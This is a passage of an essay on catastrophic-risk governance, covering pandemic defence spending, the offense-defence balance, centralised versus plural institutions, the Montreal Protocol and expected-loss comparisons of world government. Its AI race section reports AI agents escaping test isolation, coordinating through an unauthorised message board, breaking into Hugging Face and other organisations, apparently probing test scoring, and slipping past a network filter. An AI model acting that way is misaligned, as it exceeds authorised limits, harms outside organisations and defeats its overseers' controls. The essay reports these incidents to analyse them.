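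Defences may realistically reduce infections less than hoped. In a large randomised trial in rural Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues used free masks and reminders to raise mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, but confirmed symptomatic infections fell by only about 9% (*Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, 2022). Most people still went unmasked, and the masks were cloth or surgical, so the trial is weak evidence about what would happen if everyone wore respirators. Cleaner indoor air doesn't depend on people's cooperation, but there is less trial evidence on how much it reduces infections in everyday life.

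Vaccines take longer. Scientists designed and tested the first COVID-19 vaccines in a record 314 days, building on nearly 20 years of research on related coronaviruses. The White House plan aimed to cut this to 100 days for any human virus, with enough doses for all Americans by day 130 and for the world by day 200. Manufacturing would be a serious obstacle. According to the plan, Pfizer and BioNTech's five factories would have needed about three years to make 20 billion doses, or less than four months if a tenth of the usual dose had worked.

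Even a vaccine that was ready in 100 days could arrive too late if it were the only defence. If officials recognised an outbreak at 100 infections and the number doubled every three days, it would reach about 100 million in 60 days. If masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be about 100,000 infections when the vaccine was ready and 800,000 when the United States had enough of it. By day 200, when the rest of the world had enough, there could be 100 million. Most of the harm would fall on people in the countries that received vaccines last.

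Some pathogens would get past all of these defences. HIV spread for years before doctors noticed it, has killed more than 32 million people, and still has no vaccine. An attacker could also release several pathogens at once or alter one to evade existing vaccines.

### How much would it cost?

The White House plan would have cost $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years, including $41 billion for vaccines, treatments and tests. Early warning would have received $3.1 billion, and protective equipment and cleaner buildings a combined $3.1 billion, although these are the defences that could work from the first day. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), put the cost of its programme at about $10 billion a year and promised that it would effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. HIV is one reason to think this promise was far too confident.

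The White House and the commission both put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. The White House took this figure from an October 2020 article in the medical journal *JAMA* that was partly a forecast. Roughly half is lost output, and most of the rest is the monetary value assigned to death and illness. The economy later recovered faster than forecasters expected, but many more Americans died. In January 2022 the IMF forecast that the world would lose about $13.8 trillion in output by 2024. That figure doesn't include any value for lives lost.

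If a $16 trillion pandemic struck every 20 years, the average loss would be $800 billion a year, and a programme costing $10 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing 1.25% of that loss. If one struck every 100 years, the programme would have to prevent about 6%.

Congress provided little of this money. The White House asked for at least $15 billion immediately, according to ASCP's *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). The main spending bill of December 2022 contained no major new funding for preparedness, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022). Axios (2024) reported that a 2024 package offered an extra $65 million to BARDA, the federal agency that pays companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs, while taking back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money. Many provisions of the main American preparedness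 law expired in September 2023, and Congress extended several of them only until September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

The Biden administration put $5 billion into better vaccines and treatments and committed $577 million to research centres looking for antiviral drugs. The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* reports that the Trump administration ended funding for the antiviral centres in 2025 and cancelled 22 contracts for mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has lost about a quarter of its staff, and the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. The White House denies that the country is less prepared and points to its help with an Ebola outbreak in central Africa.

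In February 2026, staff at the government's main infectious disease research institute were told to delete "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website* (Van Beusekom, 2026). About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget pays for work on emerging diseases and similar threats. Congress has resisted the deepest cuts. In October, Faust (2026) wrote in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again* that Congress had rejected the president's plan to slash health spending in 2025 and looked set to do so again.

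American health agencies say they need about $53 billion over the next three fiscal years, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The $53 billion also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear emergencies. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) states that the figure is an assessed need and does not replace the president's budget request.

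| Item | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| White House plan of 2021 | $65.3 billion over 7–10 years | $6.5–9.3 billion |
| Commission's programme | Open-ended | About $10 billion |
| Health agencies' stated need, 2027–29 | About $53 billion | About $18 billion |
| The same agencies with flat funding | $20 billion | About $7 billion |
| American loss from COVID-19, if repeated every 20 years | $16 trillion each time | $800 billion |

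Economists would expect separate states to spend too little on defences that also protect foreigners. Suppose a $10 billion programme would prevent $30 billion of losses worldwide, a quarter of them in the country that pays for it. That country would lose $2.5 billion by funding the programme, whereas a world government would count the whole $30 billion as a benefit. But this difference doesn't explain the American record, because the expected benefit to Americans alone was many times the cost. Politicians get little credit for preventing a pandemic, and the leaders of a world government would have the same weak incentive.

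Defence is also much cheaper than watching everyone. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that preparing low- and middle-income countries and strengthening international health bodies would cost about $31 billion a year. That is less than $5 for each person in those countries, whereas Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would cost $140 per person.

### Can defence stay ahead of attack?

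Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called this "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, though the *d* also stands for decentralised and democratic. His examples include vaccines, cleaner air, secure software and tools for checking claims made online. Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies first, but Buterin worries much more about the power of whoever decides which ones count as protective.

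Nielsen points out that neither of them explains how to make markets reward safety. A company that cleans the air in its offices also protects the people its staff would otherwise have infected, but it can't charge them for that protection. Nielsen's suggestions include taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps through an AI danger tax. Such a tax is easier to set for harm that has already happened than for a future catastrophe. It might also discourage openly available models that benefit many people who never pay for them.

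Attackers may keep the advantage however much inventors prioritise defence. An attacker has to release a pathogen only once, in one place, while defenders need filters, masks and vaccines almost everywhere. Even if scientists discovered a dangerous virus and its vaccine on the same day, defenders would need billions of doses to counter an attacker with a few vials. Attackers can also look at which defences a country has bought and choose a weapon that avoids them.

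Software is a more hopeful case. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw independently with probability *p*. On average, the attacker finds 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that the defender misses. That is 9 flaws when *p* is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. If better AI raises *p* for both sides, software may go through a dangerous period before it becomes safer than it is now.

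The defender also has to repair the flaws, but hospitals and water companies often run old software for years. Repair is even harder in biology, because nobody can quickly immunise eight billion people.

Buterin opposes central control, but he does not rely on defence alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that the world might need the ability to cut its AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own. The three bodies could stop AI everywhere but could not keep the technology for themselves.

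### One institution or many?

States that want to govern AI together could create one global institution or rely on many. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They define centralisation as putting a subject under one umbrella body, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) does for trade. Such a body is far weaker than a world government. The alternative is a patchwork of institutions in which many bodies make rules and no single one is in charge. Its defenders call this polycentric governance.

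| | One central body | Many overlapping bodies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Its rules carry more weight | Rules may contradict each other | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the WTO |
| Cost of taking part | One set of meetings and experts | Poorer states and charities can't attend everything | Hundreds of environmental agreements overlap |
| Speed | Slow to set up | A few like-minded states can start sooner | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to take effect |
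| Failure | Everything depends on one body | Many bodies would have to fail at once | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s |
| Strictness | Strict rules put members off | Powerful states can accept some parts and refuse others | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |

Speed matters a great deal for AI. Kyoto took eleven years, which is longer than OpenAI's GPT models have existed, since they began in 2018. Talks seem to go more slowly when more countries take part. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while 125 countries took 91 months to agree a 38% cut in the round begun in 1986. The later talks also covered services, farming and patents, so the number of countries was not the only reason they took longer.

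A patchwork of international bodies allows "forum shopping", where governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the WTO, over the objections of poorer countries. But campaigners have used the same tactic to escape a deadlock. When talks on landmines stalled, they helped start a separate process that led to a ban in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar AI treaty could set a useful standard, but it would leave out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

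Lobbyists may find a central body easier to capture because they have only one target. But when governance is split among many bodies, the largest companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting, while smaller groups can't. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central institution could be better than fragmentation, but that a badly designed one could become hard to change and block better efforts. They advise watching whether the separate bodies organise themselves. This eventually happened in trade, but almost half a century passed between the first global tariff agreement and the founding of the WTO.

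A world government would end forum shopping between states and would not have to weaken its rules to attract members. But a single institutional failure would do more damage under it than under any arrangement that Cihon and colleagues considered.

### Why did the Montreal Protocol work?

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of separate states solving a global problem. In 1987 about two dozen countries agreed to limit CFCs and similar chemicals. Every UN member has since joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

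Members encouraged other countries to join by giving poorer ones ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money to replace their equipment, and by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. They can also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, without asking every parliament to approve a new treaty. An AI agreement would benefit from a similar rule, because compute thresholds go out of date quickly.

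The economics of the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites American government estimates from the 1980s that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The country would have gained about $1.4 trillion even by acting alone. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also expected to sell the replacements. By contrast, a state that stopped developing frontier AI alone would give up income and perhaps military power while its rivals carried on, and its companies would have no safe substitute to sell.

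Cheating on the Montreal Protocol also caused harm slowly. Around 2013, emissions of a banned gas called CFC-11 began to rise. Scientists noticed the rise in air samples, reported it in 2018, and traced much of it to eastern China in 2019. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action. The ozone layer could survive several years of illegal production, but a delay of a few weeks could be disastrous in a pandemic. Air samples also cannot show what a data centre is computing.

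Even this successful treaty caused a problem that a broader institution might have avoided. It encouraged companies to replace CFCs with HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues blame the lack of a central authority over the separate environmental agreements. Members agreed to phase down HFCs only in 2016, 29 years after the original treaty.

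Of the two newer technologies, DNA synthesis is the closer match, because screening is cheap and trade restrictions could help to spread it.

### What does an AI race cost in safety?

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers cut precautions because they fear losing to a rival. There is some evidence of this. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

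That summer, leading developers lost control of some of their systems. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and was supposed to have isolated them from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

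Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations since April, during badly configured tests. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computer systems.

Both companies then slowed down, though no law required them to. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

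They did not end the problem. OpenAI began releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got round a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering most training and tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

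Independent organisations helped to correct these failures. Hugging Face had good reason to publicise an attack on its own systems, and METR could publish an account that OpenAI did not write. A single global AI project might have had no outside victim or evaluator willing to publicise its failures. But the correction came after the damage, and it worked because the damage was small. If the agents had released a pathogen or disabled a power grid, a frank report six weeks later would have done little to repair the harm.

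The pauses also show how much delay a competitive company can tolerate. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues thought the United States had over China. OpenAI's lead over American rivals was much shorter, if it had one at all. Anthropic launched a new model two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced one the following week. A company might therefore stop for a few weeks after an embarrassing failure but find it very hard to stop for a year as a precaution.

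Competition doesn't fully explain the agents' escape. OpenAI's isolation failed, and engineers in a monopoly could make the same mistake. The Soviet nuclear industry had no competitors at home, yet its officials failed to warn operators properly about a known flaw in the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Rivalry may have left OpenAI less time to check its precautions, but this can't be tested because every comparable developer has rivals. There is better evidence that competition discourages long pauses, because Anthropic wrote that condition into its policy.

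### Who pays, and when?

Some of these costs fall every year, while others may not fall for decades.

| Cost | When it falls | Rough size | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defence | Every year | About $10 billion in the United States | Taxpayers |
| DNA screening | Every year | About £60 million in Britain | Suppliers and their customers |
| Overlapping institutions | Every year | Unknown | Poorer states and small organisations most of all |
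| Pausing AI development | Occasionally, for weeks so far | Unknown | The company that pauses, and its customers |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Several times in 2026 | Small so far | The organisations attacked |
| A severe pandemic | Perhaps once in several decades | $16 trillion in the United States alone | Everyone, especially the old, the poor and people who get vaccines last |
| Losing control of advanced AI | Never so far | Possibly everyone's life | Mostly people who had no say in building it |

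An average loss of $800 billion a year can mean nineteen years with no loss and one with a loss of $16 trillion. A government that cuts a $10 billion defence programme saves the money at once and will probably have left office before the next pandemic. Similarly, if an AI company takes a small risk of an enormous accident, its investors keep the profits in every year without an accident, but they can't lose more than the company is worth. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for only a sixteenth of a disaster as costly as COVID-19 was for the United States.

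Compulsory insurance could make developers pay each year for part of the rare losses they might cause. If a developer had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $16 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be $1.6 billion a year, which might persuade it to spend more on precautions. But nobody knows the true probability, and no private insurer could pay the full claim. Insurance would also be useless against an accident that destroyed civilisation, because nobody could be compensated.

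## How can the risks of central control and of pluralism be compared?

Armstrong wanted to define a tolerable world government before weighing the disasters that pluralism allows against the danger of a world tyranny. In *Singleton*, he called a world government acceptable if it is "at least as good as any developed democratic government of today".

Armstrong chose this modest standard to avoid most political arguments, since nearly everyone would prefer a democratic singleton to a despotic one. People who want a libertarian or socialist paradise have to estimate both the chance of getting it and the chance that it would then live up to their hopes, and Armstrong thinks enthusiasts are the least reliable judges of that. The remaining question is whether a singleton would reduce existential risk by more than it would increase the risk of tyranny.

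Suppose a singleton would remove 6 percentage points of catastrophe risk. If a transparent one added 3 points of tyranny risk and a secretive one added 5, both would be better than no singleton. If they added 8 and 10, neither would be. Transparency lowers the added risk by 2 points in both cases, but it changes the decision only if it brings that risk from above 6 points to below, say from 8 to 3. Armstrong's point applies equally to federalism or free speech. Most arguments for such safeguards show that one world government would be better than another, not that either would be better than separate states.

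One reader replied that transparency matters whenever it would make a singleton much better, especially if the founders' choice would be hard to change later. That is true for anyone who has already decided to build a singleton. The same reader doubted, with good reason, that it was useful to divide regimes into acceptable and unacceptable. A world government as repressive as a typical autocracy today would fail Armstrong's test, but people might reform it within a few decades, so it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. People who already live under an autocracy might hardly notice the difference. A fuller comparison has to include how bad each outcome would be.

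### A formula for the comparison

A global authority is better than pluralism only if

ΔC × L_C > ΔT × L_T + K

Here ΔC is the fall in the probability of catastrophe and L_C is the loss a catastrophe would cause. ΔT is the rise in the probability of tyranny and L_T is the loss from tyranny. K is the harm and expense of the transition, including any war over the new government, plus the harm and expense of running that government.

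Running costs are probably the least important part of the comparison. On Econlib, Caplan values a life at $10 million, so exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $70 billion. By the same method, spending $1.15 trillion a year on Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would be as bad as an annual extinction risk of about 14 in a million, or 0.14% over a century. Ten million dollars is high for a world average, and at $1 million per life the equivalent risk over a century would be 1.4%, which is no longer trivial.

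ΔT could even be negative. In a footnote to his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Caplan reports Bostrom's suggestion that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replies that a world government will begin democratically or not at all, and that the danger is what it might become once there are no free countries left. He also considers it highly implausible that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to conquer the rest, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. If he is wrong about that, pluralism carries a greater risk of tyranny than he supposes.

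ΔC might be negative too. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. One reason it gives is that a government with the power to reduce a risk may not use it. Its example is that nearly every country keeps wasteful farm subsidies because they benefit a small, politically active group. The general point is right, but farm subsidies are weak evidence about how governments would treat a threat to everyone, including their own leaders. The essay also argues that a global police state might kill so many dissenters that the killing would itself be a catastrophe.

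### An illustrative example

The probabilities below are invented and cover one century. The three bad outcomes are assumed to be mutually exclusive and equally bad, so their percentages can be added.

| Arrangement | Catastrophe | Tyranny | War in the transition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | 10% | 2% | – | 12% |
| World government | 4% | 7% | 2% | 13% |
| Verified treaty | 6% | 3% | – | 9% |

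Compared with pluralism, world government lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points but raises the risk of tyranny by 5 and of war by 2, so it is slightly worse overall. The treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 4 points but raises the risk of tyranny by just 1, so it is the best of the three. If the outcomes were independent instead of mutually exclusive, the chance of at least one would be 11.8% under pluralism, 12.5% under world government and 8.8% under the treaty, and the ranking would stay the same.

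Small changes in the estimates reverse the ranking of pluralism and world government. World government would rank above pluralism if its risk of tyranny were below 6%, or if the risk of war were below 1%. The treaty has a larger lead, but only if it works. If states signed it and then cheated so much that catastrophe remained as likely as under pluralism, its total risk would rise to 13%, the same as world government's and higher than with no treaty.

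### What if tyranny and catastrophe are not equally bad?

The next table uses the same probabilities but varies how bad tyranny is assumed to be. A catastrophe and a transition war each count as a loss of 1, and the totals are expected losses in hundredths of a catastrophe.

| Loss from tyranny, relative to a catastrophe | Pluralism | World government | Verified treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
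| 1 | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 34 | 18 |
| 10 | 30 | 76 | 36 |

World government is better than pluralism if tyranny is less than 0.8 times as bad as a catastrophe. Pluralism is better than the treaty if tyranny is more than four times as bad as a catastrophe. World government can be better than the treaty here only if the transition war is also less bad than a catastrophe. If the war were half as bad as a catastrophe, tyranny would have to be less than a quarter as bad as one for world government to be better than the treaty.

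These ratios depend heavily on what "catastrophe" and "tyranny" mean. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of humanity as the devastation of civilisation, but the survivors might recover within a century or two. A tyranny that lasted a million years could easily be more than four times as bad. If "catastrophe" meant extinction and the tyranny lasted fifty years, the ratio would be far below 0.8.

Caplan notes that even in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of the population than any other totalitarian regime, 75% of people were still alive after three years. But he wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. Ord, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, even if it eventually ends. He calls a dystopia that leaves humanity's prospects intact a dark age.

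### How much does the level of danger matter?

A world government can prevent more catastrophes if the world is more dangerous. In the first example, the treaty prevents 40% of the catastrophes that would happen under pluralism, and world government prevents 60%. Suppose those shares stay fixed, all losses are again equal, and the catastrophe risk under pluralism is *R* per cent. The totals are then *R* + 2 for pluralism, 0.6*R* + 3 for the treaty and 0.4*R* + 9 for world government.

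Pluralism is best if *R* is below 2.5%, the treaty between 2.5% and 30%, and world government above 30%. These thresholds are one way to make sense of Bostrom's remark that the weight of his argument is proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Someone who is nearly sure the hypothesis is false should set *R* low, and then even a well-designed world government isn't worth its risks.

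The treaty does well over such a wide range because it is assumed to prevent 40% of catastrophes. If it prevented only 10%, it would be best only when *R* was between 10% and 12%. The case for world government therefore depends at least as much on how badly treaties would work as on how dangerous the technologies are.

### Published estimates

Several people have tried to quantify these risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord personally estimated the existential risk over the next hundred years at about 10% from AI that does not share human goals and about 3% from engineered pandemics.

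In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger group of 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The results appear in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

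A reader commenting on 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* complained that these forecasts, made in 2022, were out of date. The reader preferred a survey of thousands of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The survey's mean is much higher than its median because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

| Estimate by | Year | What they estimated | Probability |
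|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 2008 | A totalitarian world government that emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 17% |
| Tournament experts (median) | 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| | | Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 9% |
| | | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
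| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 16.2% average, 5% median |

Caplan would lower his 5% estimate to 0.1% if the number of countries did not decrease over the next thousand years, and raise it to 25% if the number fell to one. Technology changed his estimate less. Cheap genetic screening for personality would lower the figure to 3% if parents controlled the screening and raise it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

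Caplan's numbers don't fit his text very well. If a single world government would bring a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism, and the overall chance is 5%, the chance of a single world government can be at most 20%. Yet he writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. He may have meant a looser union of separate countries. Otherwise, one of his estimates has to change.

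80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower than Caplan's estimate of 5%, because most long-lasting regimes would not last forever. But Caplan's estimate is for a regime that lasts a thousand years, so part of the disagreement comes from estimating different things.

### Why can't these estimates settle the question?

The formula requires the probability of catastrophe both with and without a global authority. Most published estimates are for the future the forecaster expects, so they already include some guess about how governments will respond. Ord, for example, assumed that humanity would make serious efforts to reduce the risks, and thought the danger would be about twice as high if it carried on as usual. Caplan is the only forecaster in the table who compares a united world with a divided one, and he covers only the risk of tyranny.

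If the estimates are combined anyway, the result depends heavily on whose estimates are used. Caplan's 25%, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 2.8% per century. Suppose a world government added that much risk of tyranny and prevented 60% of existential catastrophes. On the superforecasters' extinction estimate, it would remove 0.6 percentage points of risk, far less than it added. On the experts' estimate, it would remove 3.6 points, enough to outweigh the added risk of tyranny but not that risk plus a 2% risk of war. On Ord's estimate, it would remove 10 points and be clearly worthwhile.

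More discussion might not narrow the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument in the tournament barely changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. In a later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Even if the two groups agreed about everything else, the worried group could see world government as essential while the sceptics saw it as absurd.

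The forecasters' records don't help much either. By mid-2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so there is little reason to prefer one group's long-term forecasts. The questions covered subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks, which someone could predict well while being badly wrong about extinction.

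Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people may look for evidence that supports their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the highest estimates, but if the danger grows with AI's abilities, accurate forecasts would also be low for the near future and high for later.

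Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good early indicators are hard to find. Ord presented his numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude, a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. In the illustrative example, a change of just over one percentage point reversed the ranking of world government and pluralism, so estimates that could be several times too high or too low can't settle the comparison.

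How bad tyranny is compared with extinction is a moral judgement, so better forecasts wouldn't settle it. *Democratising Risk* argues that researchers should state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, and that the field should make its judgements more democratically. This seems particularly important for world government, since everyone would have to live under it, including people who think its founders overestimated the danger.

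### Should institutions come before the danger?

Bostrom argues that if governments are unsure how dangerous the world is and wait for a specific threat to appear, they may act too late. A High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build, far longer than a new biological danger might allow. The need for it could even become clear only after it should have been in place, he argues, if people deny the danger or if explaining it would tell attackers what to do.

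As a compromise, he proposes building the surveillance system in advance but keeping most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future government would only have to turn it on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and very dangerous if they panicked or turned malicious.

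Bostrom replies that waiting also risks tyranny. A government that builds a surveillance system in a crisis may take less care over safeguards than one that starts in calmer times, so building a well-designed system now might prevent a worse one later.

A rough calculation can include both arguments. Suppose there is a 10% chance over fifty years of a danger that only mass surveillance could stop, and half of such dangers would come too quickly to build a surveillance system in time. Suppose also that a system built in a crisis has a 20% chance of leading to tyranny. Waiting then carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and a 1% risk of tyranny. If the two are equally bad, keeping a system in reserve is better only if its own risk of tyranny over the fifty years is below 6%. If the chance of such a danger is 2% instead of 10%, the limit falls to 1.2%.

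This is generous to the reserve system, since it assumes the system would catch every attacker once someone switched it on. Less dangerous tools can also be kept in reserve. An idle vaccine factory can start making vaccines against a new pathogen, and a registry of AI chips can help inspectors enforce a later agreement, but neither would be much use to a dictator.

Caplan thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He argues that many problems that seemed intolerable turned out to be tolerable, and that countries that waged "total war" on poverty often starved. But policies on poverty are a poor guide to a threat that could kill billions in a few months. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action.

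A better argument for delay is that people can strengthen a treaty later but may never be able to undo a world government. Suppose the catastrophe risk under pluralism is either 5% or 45%, with a 70% chance that it is 45%. Under the earlier formulas, creating a world government now gives a total risk of 22.2%, slightly less than the 22.8% from relying permanently on a treaty. But if states began with a treaty, learned the true catastrophe risk in time, and created a world government only if that risk was high, the total would be 20.7%. Starting with a treaty is better if the chance of learning in time is above about 29%.

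The calculation assumes that a later transition would be no more violent than an early one, which may be wrong if the later one happens in a crisis. The case for waiting also depends on what people could learn in the meantime. Better safety research or a few years of inspections could show how well a treaty controls AI, but for pathogens, the first clear evidence of danger might be an attack.

Temporary powers might offer some of the benefits of acting early without a permanent commitment. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* suggested that existential risk may be unusually high for a limited period, and that strong surveillance of particular activities might be worthwhile only during that period. The essay's author replied that this works only if member states can reliably take the powers back afterwards, which they could do under a treaty but probably not under a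 world government.
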